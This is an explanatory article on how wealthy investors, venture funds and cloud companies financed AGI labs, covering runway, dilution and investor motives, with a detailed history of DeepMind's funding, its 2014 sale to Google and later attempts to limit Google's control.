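# Billionaire funding of AGI labs and its effects on speed, secrecy and sale

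## How investors with strong views on AGI finance research labs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. There is no agreed test for it, and the companies trying to build it define it differently. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who later invested in two of those companies, told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that language models already met the weaker definitions and that people were moving the goalposts.

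Since 2010, a small group of very rich people has paid for much of the early work at the seven AGI labs whose histories follow. The best known are DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. The others are Vicarious, Inflection, Safe Superintelligence and Elon Musk's xAI. Several of their backers were AGI-motivated investors, meaning that their beliefs about AGI, hopeful or fearful, were a main reason for investing. What these investors can get from a lab still depends on ordinary finance: how fast the lab spends, what rights their shares carry, and when the money has to come back.

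### Why the labs need so much money

A pre-revenue lab sells nothing yet, so it depends on money from investors and donors. OpenAI was in that position in 2019, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue". The company had made its investors a soft promise that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman insisted he meant it (Merchant, 2024, *AI Generated Business*).

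Most of the money goes on computing. A lab trains a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, which it usually rents from a cloud company, and it pays for more computing whenever a customer uses the model. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training the models then under way at close to $1 billion and predicted $5 billion to $10 billion for 2025 and 2026. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, cites the forecast. Researchers are also scarce. Google and Facebook were already competing in the 2010s to hire leading scientists and buy promising startups, so a new lab had to offer competitive salaries or shares.

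Revenue does not immediately end a lab's need for outside money. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025, spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure and made an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to its leaked prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*). The prospectus also shows a net loss of $42 billion, but the operating loss is the better guide to what running the lab cost, because $34 billion of the net loss was an accounting charge connected with the company's fundraising (Deutscher, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*). OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45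 Billion This Year* (2026).

A lab can leave this phase. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.286 billion in revenue and $8.945 billion in computing and infrastructure expense (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Its cash flow for those six months was positive $3.9 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). But by then it had committed to spend $518 billion on computing over about a decade, four fifths of it under contracts that it cannot cancel or must pay for even if the machines sit idle. A lab with such obligations depends on customers much as a younger lab depends on investors.

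Runway is the time a company can operate before its cash runs out. A startup with $10 million in the bank that loses $500,000 a month has 20 months of runway. Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover about two and a half more years of operating losses at that year's rate. This is a rough estimate because operating losses don't exactly match cash spent. Founders cannot wait until the last month to look for more money, because investors offer worse terms to a company they know is desperate.

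### Rounds, dilution and control

Labs raise money in rounds. In each round, a lab and its investors agree on its value, and the lab issues new shares at a price based on that value. If an investor pays $10 million for 20 percent of a lab, the lab is valued at $50 million including the new cash, or $40 million without it.

Suppose there are 100 shares after this purchase and the investor holds 20. To raise more money, the lab later issues 33⅓ new shares to other investors, who then own a quarter of the company. The first investor's 20 shares are now 15 percent of the total, and another round of the same proportions reduces that to 11.25 percent. This fall in an owner's percentage is called dilution. The smaller stake can still be worth more than the larger one was if the lab's value has risen enough between rounds. A lab that spends more than it earns for ten years will dilute its first backers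 many times unless they keep buying shares.

Investors in startups usually receive preferred shares, while founders and staff hold common shares. Under the most common kind of preference, when the company is sold, a preferred shareholder can either take back the original investment before common shareholders receive anything, or convert to common shares and take a percentage of the price. If the lab in the example sold for only $50 million, 11.25 percent would be $5.6 million, so the investor would take the $10 million instead, provided that later investors' preferences left enough to pay it. Converting is better for the investor if the price is above about $89 million. A mediocre sale can therefore satisfy the investors but leave the founders with very little.

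Ownership is a poor guide to who directs a lab, because people who own little can hold control rights (votes, board seats, vetoes and contract terms) and large owners can lack them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits, held by a company the founders organised. Another class of shares, held mainly by Anthropic's strategic business partners, has full economic rights but no votes. Tallinn's biography in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* (2020) lists him as a former "investor director" of DeepMind, a seat that let him question the founders and see the company's plans regardless of how much he owned.

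### Four sources of money

Labs have drawn on gifts, personal fortunes, venture funds and large companies.

| Source | When the money must come back | What the giver can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to a non-profit | Never | No shares or profits; conditions on the gift, sometimes a board seat |
| Personal investment | When the owner chooses | Shares, votes, information, sometimes a board seat |
| Venture fund | After about ten years, on paper | The same, plus a route to a sale or stock market listing |
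| Strategic investor | No fixed date | Cloud contracts, access to models, exclusivity, consultation |

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with seed money from technology billionaires, Amazon and venture capitalists. A donor to a non-profit has no stake to sell, but one who has given only a small part of his pledge can use the unpaid remainder to influence a lab that has already budgeted for it.

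A billionaire investing his own fortune can wait longer for a return than other investors can, since he has no backers to repay. But the funding depends on one person, who may quarrel with the founders, lose money elsewhere or change his mind, and a lab with a single large backer has no committee to appeal to. The line between personal and institutional investment is not always clear. Peter Thiel, for example, backed DeepMind through a venture firm, Founders Fund, so the investment combined his own convictions with other people's money.

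A venture fund collects money from outside investors such as pension funds and endowments, and its managers promise to invest it and return the proceeds within a fixed fund life, usually ten years. To pay its backers, the fund needs an exit, such as a sale or a listing, that turns its shares into cash. Barrot (2014), in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, followed the investments of 3,435 funds from 1980 to 2010 and found that this deadline changes what managers buy. Compared with funds in their first three years, older funds chose companies that were 3.5 years older on average and had already raised more rounds of funding. Corporate funds and "evergreen" funds, which reinvest their proceeds and usually have no end date, showed no such pattern, so the deadline is a more convincing explanation than the ageing of a fund's managers.

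Barrot's results mostly concern which companies a fund picks, and the evidence is thinner on how a fund affects companies it already owns. Barrot cites an earlier finding that funds close to liquidation sell their companies at lower prices. *Dream Maker vs. Dream Taker* (Yao, 2019), a doctoral thesis on startup boards, describes strong pressure to exit as a fund nears its end. Collab Fund, itself an investor, writes in *How A 10-year Fund Life Impacts Your Startup* that most funds expect three to five times their money within ten years, preferably within seven or five, and that this forces sales at times that are nearly always wrong for the business.

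The deadline is flexible, however. Only about 7 percent of venture funds liquidate within a decade, and the median fund takes slightly more than 14 years, according to Institutional Investor's *The New Reality of the 14 Year Venture Capital Fund*. Barrot also found that fund age mattered less when markets were booming, as they have been for most of the period since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Fund life probably put more pressure on labs that raised money in the early 2010s than on those that did so in the 2020s.

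Strategic investors are companies that want a customer, a supplier or access to technology as well as a return. The FTC staff examined three such partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using internal documents up to September 2024. Much of the money returned to the investors as spending on their cloud services. Google had reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. One cloud company reasoned in internal documents that it risked little, since it could use or resell the machines if its partner ran out of funds. The terms also affected the labs' work. At least one partnership gave the cloud company a right to be consulted, and at least one effectively barred the lab from releasing a new model before it was available on the partner's cloud. Amazon and Google reportedly held only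 non-voting shares in Anthropic, so a strategic investor can influence a lab through contracts without having votes.

Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* argues that even famous researchers with billions in funding struggle to compete with companies that can pay for infrastructure out of existing profits, and that these companies may end up buying the startups that run short of money.

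### Three motives

Some AGI-motivated investors want AGI sooner because they expect it to cure diseases or revive economic growth. Others think it is coming anyway and want to influence how people build it. Nearly all of them also want to make money.

Tallinn has described the second motive most plainly. He told Hsu that he backs AI companies to "have a voice in a company and displace investors that do not care". He also tries not to speed the companies up, so he always remains a small investor. These aims conflict, because a small stake gives him little influence. When Hsu asked whether he goes to Anthropic and tells Amodei to stop, Tallinn answered that he does not try, because it would not work. His argument about speed also holds only when other investors want the shares, since his money then replaces theirs and the lab raises no more than it would have without him. Otherwise, his money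 extends the lab's runway, and his name may attract other investors.

Wanting to influence AGI easily leads to wanting to build it quickly. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A lab founded on that reasoning is useful only if it is fast. Merchant argues that Musk's public worry about safety also served the commercial purposes of holding back Google and giving a latecomer a way into the field. The evidence is largely circumstantial, based on biographers' accounts and on who stood to gain, and it does not show that the worry was insincere.

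An investor who believes that AGI will transform the world probably has more than one motive for funding a lab. That belief gives him reason to think that AGI's owners will become extraordinarily rich, that its design matters more than almost anything else, and that its benefits are worth having early. Because the same belief supports all three motives, his speeches rarely show which is strongest. The terms he asks for and his response to offers to buy the lab are better evidence.

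### When to sell

If a larger company offers $600 million for the lab, the investor who paid $10 million and now holds 11.25 percent has a stake worth $67.5 million, or 6.75 times the original investment. If the offer comes four years after the investment, the compound return is about 61 percent a year (1.61⁴ ≈ 6.75). If it comes after ten years, the return is about 21 percent a year.

A venture fund would find the early offer hard to refuse. It exceeds the usual target of three to five times the money invested, arrives well within the fund's life, and gives the managers a success to show when they raise their next fund. By waiting, the fund would risk losing all of this if the lab failed.

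But by year four the 61 percent is already earned, and the choice between selling and waiting depends on whether the stake will grow faster from then on than the money would elsewhere. If the investor could make 15 percent a year on other things, the $67.5 million would become about $156 million by year ten. If the lab needs two more rounds in the meantime, each diluting the stake by another quarter, the investor will own 6.33 percent. For waiting to break even, the lab would then have to be worth about $2.5 billion in year ten, far more than most startups are ever worth.

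If the investor believes that the lab will be worth $100 billion if it succeeds in building AGI and nothing if it fails, the stake would bring $6.33 billion on success. Waiting then pays, on average, if the chance of success is above roughly 2.5 percent. An investor who puts the chance at 10 percent should refuse the $600 million, while one who has read the same accounts but puts it at 1 percent should accept. The University of Michigan turned an early $20 million investment in OpenAI into $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, but a single success picked out afterwards is weak evidence of the odds an investor faced at the start.

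A fund manager may share the optimist's estimate and still have to sell, because the backers want their money back. In theory the fund could sell its shares to a more patient investor at a fair price, without pushing for a sale of the whole lab. Barrot points out that this often fails with young companies because outsiders know much less than insiders about what the company has, so they offer less. The problem is worse for a lab that has no revenue and keeps its research secret. An investor using his own fortune can wait, and if he invested for influence he has a further reason to do so, since a sale of the lab hands control to the buyer. But an owner of 11.25 percent cannot normally block a sale that the founders and the other shareholders want, unless he negotiated a veto when he invested.

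## DeepMind, 2010 to 2014: from first investment to the sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Hassabis, the chief executive, was the world's second-best chess player of his age at 13, and later designed video games and earned a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg, a researcher from New Zealand, had helped popularise the term AGI, and Suleyman had run a mental health helpline at 19. They had no product in mind. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for his history of the lab, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Hassabis would gladly have pursued AGI at a university and started a company only because he could not.

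London had few investors for a company like DeepMind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis had tried to raise money there in the late 1990s for his first business, a games studio. A man who described himself as a venture capitalist gave him lunch and far too much to drink, then offered him a job as a currency trader. Hassabis went to California to raise money for DeepMind.

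### Peter Thiel's interest in AGI

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, had by then spent several years around the few people who took AGI seriously. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes a party at his San Francisco house that launched the second Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the idea that machines will overtake human intelligence and change the world very quickly. Thiel advised the Singularity Institute, the research group behind the conference. He was also an early funder of the institute, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, which uses its later name, MIRI.

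According to Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017), Thiel told the audience at the 2007 summit to invest on the assumption that the singularity would turn out well, because correctly predicting the end of the world still wouldn't make them much money.

Thiel gave a more serious argument in a talk in October 2009. A New Atlantis blogger who covered it live reported that he asked the audience which dangers worried them. About 10 percent raised their hands for robots killing humans, and about 30 percent for the singularity taking too long. Thiel said that the delay was perhaps the most dangerous of all. He argued that every loan is a claim on the future, and that borrowers as a whole can repay only if the economy keeps growing. He saw the financial crisis as really a technology crisis, because people had borrowed against growth that new inventions had failed to produce. When the blogger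 asked what would happen when growth reached its limits, Thiel replied that people would have to deal with that when it came.

Thiel made these remarks to a friendly audience, but he made them ten months before Hassabis asked him for anything, so they are fairly good evidence that he wanted AGI soon for reasons other than profit.

### The first round

Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the summit. In August 2010, he spoke there about what neuroscience could teach the builders of AGI. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, Hassabis used the lecture as a pretext to get the one minute he needed with Thiel. Legg helped him get that meeting. According to *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's book, Legg knew Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known thinker, who introduced the founders to Thiel.

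Hassabis used that minute to talk about chess instead of his company. He had read everything he could find about Thiel and knew that Thiel had played as a junior, according to tianpan.co (2026), a blog that summarises Mallaby's book chapter by chapter. Hassabis suggested that the tension between the bishop and the knight, which move differently but have roughly equal value, keeps the game interesting. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, and Hassabis pitched his company there.

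The company that became DeepMind was incorporated on 23 September 2010 and took that name on 15 November, according to the official UK register (Companies House, *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*).

Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million in its first round, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Thiel invested through his venture firm, Founders Fund. Mallaby describes the investment as $2 million for about half the company and says that nobody else was willing to invest. Their figures for Thiel's contribution roughly match, since £1.4 million was a little over $2 million at 2010 exchange rates, but Hodson's figures imply that other investors contributed £600,000. If the whole £2 million bought half the company, Thiel's share of the round bought about 35 percent.

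Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley. Hassabis later said that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and regarded the Valley's power as "sort of mythical", according to Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Hassabis refused because he hoped to recruit European scientists at a distance from investors who expected quick products. Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder and a partner at Founders Fund, settled the matter by offering to fly to London for board meetings. Nosek took a seat on the board, but the founders always held a majority, so Founders Fund could question the company's plans or decline to fund them but could not outvote the founders.

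### Later backers and Thiel's withdrawal

Tallinn has written that he took no part in DeepMind's 2010 series A round. His investment fund joined the series B and series C rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

Elon Musk also bought a small stake. He and Hassabis met because Thiel had backed them both. According to Mallaby, Musk said his rocket company was the most important project in the world, because a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him there. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to work on AI too.

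Meanwhile, Founders Fund was losing its enthusiasm. Thiel had set up the firm so that partners could make investments they believed in without a vote, because he thought voting produced a portfolio of mediocre companies that nobody objected to. This had suited a $2 million investment in DeepMind. Mallaby told Ferriss that as the sums grew in series B and C, the other partners began to ask whether there would ever be a product. Hassabis found the question exasperating because he thought AGI would transform or replace every product, and that anyone who asked which one DeepMind would sell had not understood AGI.

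By late 2012, according to Mallaby, Thiel had decided that DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream to deserve more of his money. That year, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had recognised objects in photographs better than any earlier method, and large companies were starting to compete for people who knew the technique. "Mainstream" was still a strange word for AGI research, but an investor who looks for ideas that others dismiss would see these events as a reason to leave.

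Thiel's 2009 argument implied the opposite. If the greatest danger was that AGI would come too late, he should have been most willing to invest when the methods began to work and the lab needed more money to use them. His beliefs probably explain why he made a first investment that almost nobody else would make, but they were not enough to keep him investing once the price had risen.

This affected DeepMind's series C round, in which the company aimed to raise $65 million. Nosek had repeatedly promised Hassabis that Founders Fund would lead the round. A lead investor negotiates the price and puts in a large share of the money, which gives other investors the confidence to follow. At the last minute, Nosek phoned to say that his partners would not lead.

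Suleyman turned to Solina Chau, whose firm, Horizons Ventures, invests the private fortune of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. DeepMind had first offered her $2.5 million of the round, but she had wanted more. According to tianpan.co, she then invested $13.6 million. Founders Fund contributed $9.2 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million, less than 40% of the target.

The objections to the failed round that Mallaby describes concerned the missing product and the size of the cheques. The blog instead attributes the failure to the conflict between a venture fund's need for an exit within ten years and the decades that AGI research takes. That conflict is real but unlikely to have decided this case, because Founders Fund had bought its first shares only two or three years earlier. An approaching deadline would also have given the partners a reason to seek a buyer for the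 shares they already had.

### Whether DeepMind had to sell

Accounts differ on whether Hassabis needed to sell DeepMind. Hodson writes that he did not, because the company had plenty of cash and he had sketched a business in which it would design games to pay for its research. In Mallaby's version, fundraising had worn Hassabis out. He was spending half his time promoting the company in California and hated it, as *Book Review* puts it, so he concluded that he would have to find a buyer.

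Suleyman had his own doubts about the investors. When someone questioned whether DeepMind's backers would fight for its independence, he replied that the company had three billionaires behind it: Thiel, Chau and Musk. He later admitted that he was bluffing. All three had invested, but none had promised to fund a decade of research, and Thiel's firm had just declined to lead a $65 million round.

Neither account is neutral. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but Hassabis refused to be interviewed, and the article gives no figure or source for the cash. Hassabis did cooperate with Mallaby, but only many years later, when critics in Britain were complaining that DeepMind had sold too cheaply to an American company. He therefore had some interest in remembering that he had little choice.

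The two versions can be reconciled. With about 50 researchers and $25 million from its latest round, the series C, DeepMind may well have had enough money to keep going for some time, but it did not have enough to grow into the lab that Hassabis wanted. In 2015, the year after the sale, DeepMind lost £54.3 million, of which £44.3 million was payroll and related costs. At that rate, the series C, worth about £15 million, would have lasted less than four months. An independent DeepMind would have grown more slowly, but it would also have had to compete for researchers with companies that could pay much more.

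Founders Fund refused to finance an independent DeepMind on the scale its founders wanted, which made an offer from a rich company much more attractive. But DeepMind could probably have survived without selling, and its investors did not force a sale, since the founders controlled the board.

### The bidding in 2013

Musk may have set off Google's purchase of DeepMind, which he later tried to stop. According to *Book Review*, he brought the lab to Google's attention by boasting about his investment to his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Page needed little persuading that AI mattered. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and early in his career Page said he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

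Page made his case to Hassabis as they walked in the grounds of a rented castle where Musk was giving a party. He argued that Hassabis could spend most of his career building a company rich enough to support AGI research, or he could use one that already existed. "Why don't you take advantage of what I've already created?" he asked. The argument appealed to Hassabis because he had only ever seen DeepMind as a means to AGI, but it left open who would control the technology if the research succeeded.

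Hassabis also approached Facebook, partly to make Google move faster. Facebook's head of corporate development, Amin Zoufonoun, opened talks, and the company proposed a lower price per share than Google but large bonuses for the founders, so Hassabis could say afterwards that "Facebook offered more money". Investors such as Founders Fund would have received only the price of their shares, so they would have made more from a sale to Google, while the founders would have made more from a sale to Facebook.

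Over dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house, Hassabis tested how much Facebook's chief executive cared about AI. Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about it, but he was just as enthusiastic when Hassabis brought up virtual reality, augmented reality and 3D printing. Hassabis took this to mean that AI would be one interest among many at Facebook and continued with Google. Zuckerberg later acknowledged, with good humour, that Hassabis had used him to get a better deal.

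Facebook also tried to recruit DeepMind's staff through Yann LeCun, a leading researcher on neural networks whom it had hired in December 2013 to run its new AI laboratory. This was a serious threat because DeepMind had no revenue and no product, so if enough of its researchers had left, Google would have had little to buy.

Google's negotiator, Don Harrison, proposed paying about $10 million for each of DeepMind's 30 to 40 core researchers, or $300 million to $400 million in total. Suleyman had tried to delay discussing price by first asking about research budgets, computing power, hiring and independence. He and Hassabis replied that the proposal valued DeepMind at slightly less than half its worth, and they used Facebook's interest to support their case. Mallaby gives the final price as $650 million, or about $16 million to $22 million per core researcher.

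Towards the end of the year, Musk heard that Google was about to buy the lab. He and Page had already quarrelled over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Page had called him a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species, and Musk had replied that he was "pro-human". Musk and Nosek then tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on a Skype call to Hassabis, and Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", according to an extract in Time from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk.

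Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis turned Musk down because Musk had no serious computing power at the time. Musk may never have made a complete offer, since tianpan.co reports that no written terms reached DeepMind's board. He would also have struggled to raise the money without Thiel. Isaacson attributes Musk's interest to worry about Page's indifference to human survival, while Mallaby puts more weight on Musk's wish to be the dominant industrialist of the century. Both could be true, and either is consistent with Musk's next step, helping to found OpenAI in 2015.

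Nosek's part in this is harder to explain by money. He represented Founders Fund on DeepMind's board and tried to stop the sale, even though his firm was about to make well over $100 million from it. He may still have cared about profit, since Musk's group would also have had to pay the shareholders, but his first concern seems to have been who bought the lab.

Before the sale closed, Google also inspected DeepMind's code. Google had engineers who could judge the programs, whereas DeepMind's own investors had known too little about the research to judge it, which had hurt the company in its dealings with them. Most partners at Founders Fund had relied on what Nosek told them when he came back from London.

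The best of those programs played video games. Given only the pixels on the screen and the score, it learned by trial and error which moves raised the score. Earlier attempts to train neural networks this way had often failed because successive moments of a game are so alike that the network keeps overwriting what it just learned. DeepMind's program stored its past experiences and trained on a random mixture of them, which made learning much more stable. It also used a second copy of the network, updated only occasionally, to provide a steady target for learning. With no changes between games, the program beat all previous methods on six of seven Atari games and the best human scores on three.

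DeepMind published these results in December 2013, after months of negotiation, so the results cannot have started the bidding. They did show outsiders what the investment had produced.

### The terms of sale

Google announced the purchase on 26 January 2014. Hassabis and Suleyman had insisted on several conditions, and Google accepted them.

- DeepMind would stay in London and direct its own research. Both Google and Facebook had originally wanted it to move to Silicon Valley.
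- Nobody would use its technology for military purposes.
- An independent board would oversee the ethics and safety of its work.

Accounts of the board's powers differ. According to tianpan.co, the board would consist of scientists, philosophers and other experts, with authority over how all of Google used DeepMind's technology. Hodson describes a narrower and legally stronger arrangement. According to a person familiar with it, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, and prevented Google from taking control of the intellectual property on its own.

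Another of Hodson's sources said all three founders sat on this board. If so, the board was partly a way for them to keep control of AGI after selling their shares, and it was more independent of Google than of DeepMind. Neither company published the agreement, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it.

These conditions were remarkable for a company with no revenue. DeepMind could demand them because Google was buying people who might leave, and because Facebook was a credible alternative buyer. Most of that bargaining power ended with the sale, since DeepMind could no longer threaten to sell to someone else. After that, the founders depended on a contract and on their staff's willingness to leave with them. The board met only once, according to tianpan.co.

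### What the investors earned

Reports of the price Google paid for DeepMind range from $400 million to $658 million. Fortune (2023), following Isaacson, gives $500 million, and Hodson gives $600 million. Mallaby has given both $650 million and a more exact figure of £400 million, or $658 million. Some early press reports gave $400 million, possibly because someone confused pounds with dollars.

DeepMind's annual return to Companies House, a more reliable starting point, lists 16,406,358 shares at the time of the sale. Pulse Nigeria reports the main holdings. The values below assume that Google paid the same price for every share.

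| Shareholder | Shares | Percentage | Value at $500 million | Value at $600 million | Value at $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4 | $137 million | $164 million | $178 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9 | $105 million | $126 million | $136 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3 | $26 million | $32 million | $34 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5 | $22 million | $27 million | $29 million |
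| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1 | $15 million | $18 million | $20 million |

Founders Fund was the largest single shareholder, but DeepMind's three founders together owned more, 30.7 percent. Tallinn's 1 percent would have been worth about $6.5 million at the highest of these prices.

It is reasonable to assume that all shares received the same price. Investors had put a little over $50 million into DeepMind, so at any of the reported prices they would normally have made more by taking their percentage of the sale than by asking for their original money back. Options held by founders or staff would reduce everyone's percentage somewhat. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a review of Mallaby's book, reports that Hassabis netted $136 million. That is exactly the value of his shares at a sale price of $650 million, which supports both the assumption and the higher price,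 unless someone calculated the figure by multiplying his percentage by that price.

Hodson reports that Thiel and other early investors earned a return of 5,000 percent, or a profit of 50 times what they paid. At that rate, the first $2 million grew to $102 million, but Founders Fund's whole stake was worth $178 million. The difference comes from shares the fund bought in later rounds. If the 5,000 percent is right, its first shares made up 15.7 percent of DeepMind at the time of the sale, and the later ones 11.7 percent.

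Dilution makes this plausible. If Thiel's £1.4 million bought about 35 percent of the company in 2010, two further rounds that each diluted his stake by a third would have left him with 15.6 percent (35 × ⅔ × ⅔). If he started with half the company, as Mallaby says, each round would have had to dilute his stake by about 44 percent to leave him with the same share. Hodson's account of the first round therefore fits the reported return a little better.

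Founders Fund's return on its total investment was lower. It paid about $2 million in the first round and $9.2 million in series C, so $178 million was at most 16 times what it invested, and less if it also bought shares in series B. That return, made in a little over three years, was still well above the usual venture target.

Musk had tried to prevent the sale, but he received perhaps $20 million from it. Tallinn lost the shareholding that had given him a say in DeepMind. Thiel had wanted AGI to come sooner, and the sale served that aim well. Mallaby told Ferriss that Google spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the next ten years.

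An independent DeepMind would have had to raise that money itself or do much less research. Founders Fund might have earned far more by holding its shares into the 2020s, when investors valued leading AI labs at hundreds of billions of dollars. But each new funding round would have diluted its stake, and a fund that invested in 2010 would nominally have had to return its backers' money by about 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release.

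## DeepMind after the sale: the attempt to limit Google's control

Google owned every share in DeepMind from January 2014, so the founders no longer had any shareholder votes. But Google had accepted conditions when it bought the company, and the founders spent the next seven years trying to turn those conditions into a structure that Google could not undo.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

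An owner can normally decide what happens to everything a company makes, because it can replace directors who refuse. The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Hodson revealed in 2019, made an exception for AGI. Even if Google had dismissed Hassabis, it would still have needed the consent of the agreement's Ethics Board to take control of an AGI that his team had built. Hodson's source, a person familiar with the sale, considered this solid legal protection.

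According to Hodson, however, the protection covered only AGI, which nobody had yet built. There is no agreed test for AGI, so someone would have had to decide when DeepMind had built it, and Hodson does not report who. Until then, Google could apparently use DeepMind's inventions short of AGI without asking the board, and these were all that DeepMind was likely to produce for years.

Outsiders could not check any of this. Hodson's account of the unpublished contract rests on anonymous sources, the companies had not named the board's members, and the researchers had signed strict non-disclosure agreements. DeepMind told Hodson only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

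It was just as uncertain whether the contract could be enforced. DeepMind would probably have had to sue its only shareholder, which was also paying its staff. A regulator or a worried researcher who suspected a breach had no text to compare with Google's actions.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The oversight board that Google had promised met once, in August 2015, at the offices of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* (Mowshowitz, 2026), calls the meeting informal and says the companies effectively abandoned the board afterward. It is unclear whether this was the Ethics Board that Hodson described.

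Musk's role as host helps to explain why. By the end of the year he had helped found OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, and several people who had worked at DeepMind joined it. An oversight board needs to know what a lab can do and what it plans next, and DeepMind could hardly tell that to a competitor.

Musk was only part of the difficulty. In 2015 few people outside the labs took AGI seriously enough to want a place on such a board, and those who did probably had their own plans for AGI. Members without such plans would have been easier to trust with DeepMind's secrets, but they might have known too little to challenge what the company told them.

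### Project Mario

Google reorganised in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet, which allowed parts of the business to become separate companies. Waymo, the self-driving car unit, soon became one. Hassabis wanted the same for DeepMind, but Alphabet executives, including chief financial officer Ruth Porat, opposed it, according to three people familiar with the effort. The executives argued that AI was too strategic to let go and that DeepMind, unlike Waymo, would have only one customer, Google.

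The founders kept trying to limit Google's control, in an effort code-named Project Mario. Most of the detail comes from Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, who gave Mallaby long interviews, so this account probably reflects the founders' view of events better than Google's.

The proposed board would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each company's members voted together, either side would have needed two of the independents for a majority, so control of the board would have depended on which independents were chosen.

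By 2016 the plan had reached a term sheet, a short summary of a deal's main points that usually comes before a binding contract. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in the reorganisation, then objected. Page, who now ran Alphabet, had been Hassabis's main ally in the company, but Pichai ran the business that earned the money and stood to use DeepMind's research.

DeepMind's founders therefore planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors so that they would not depend on Pichai for money. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who later started Inflection with Suleyman, to pledge $1 billion of it, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders announced that they planned to break away from Google.

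DeepMind's accounts suggest how long this money would have lasted. The company lost £282 million (roughly $360 million) in 2017, more than five times its loss two years earlier. Hoffman's pledge would have covered less than three years of losses at the 2017 rate, and the full $5 billion would have covered about 14. But if losses had continued to double every year, $5 billion would have lasted less than three years. An independent DeepMind would also have had to pay market prices for computing and find new customers, since it had billed Alphabet companies £54 million for its services in 2017.

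The founders wanted the new DeepMind to be a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities and clubs. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and the members promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if it fails. Because it has no shares, nobody can buy control of it, but an investor also has no stake that could rise in value. Hoffman's $1 billion would have been close to a gift unless the lawyers had found another way to repay him, such as a share of a subsidiary's profits. The structure would probably have put off most venture funds, which need to be able to sell their stakes.

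The arrangement might have suited Google better, since Google could recover its money through access to the research. Under terms discussed in 2018, Google would have provided $15 billion over ten years to a lab it no longer fully controlled. That is $1.5 billion a year, about four times DeepMind's loss in 2017. If Google seriously considered paying so much, the most likely reason is that it feared losing the researchers.

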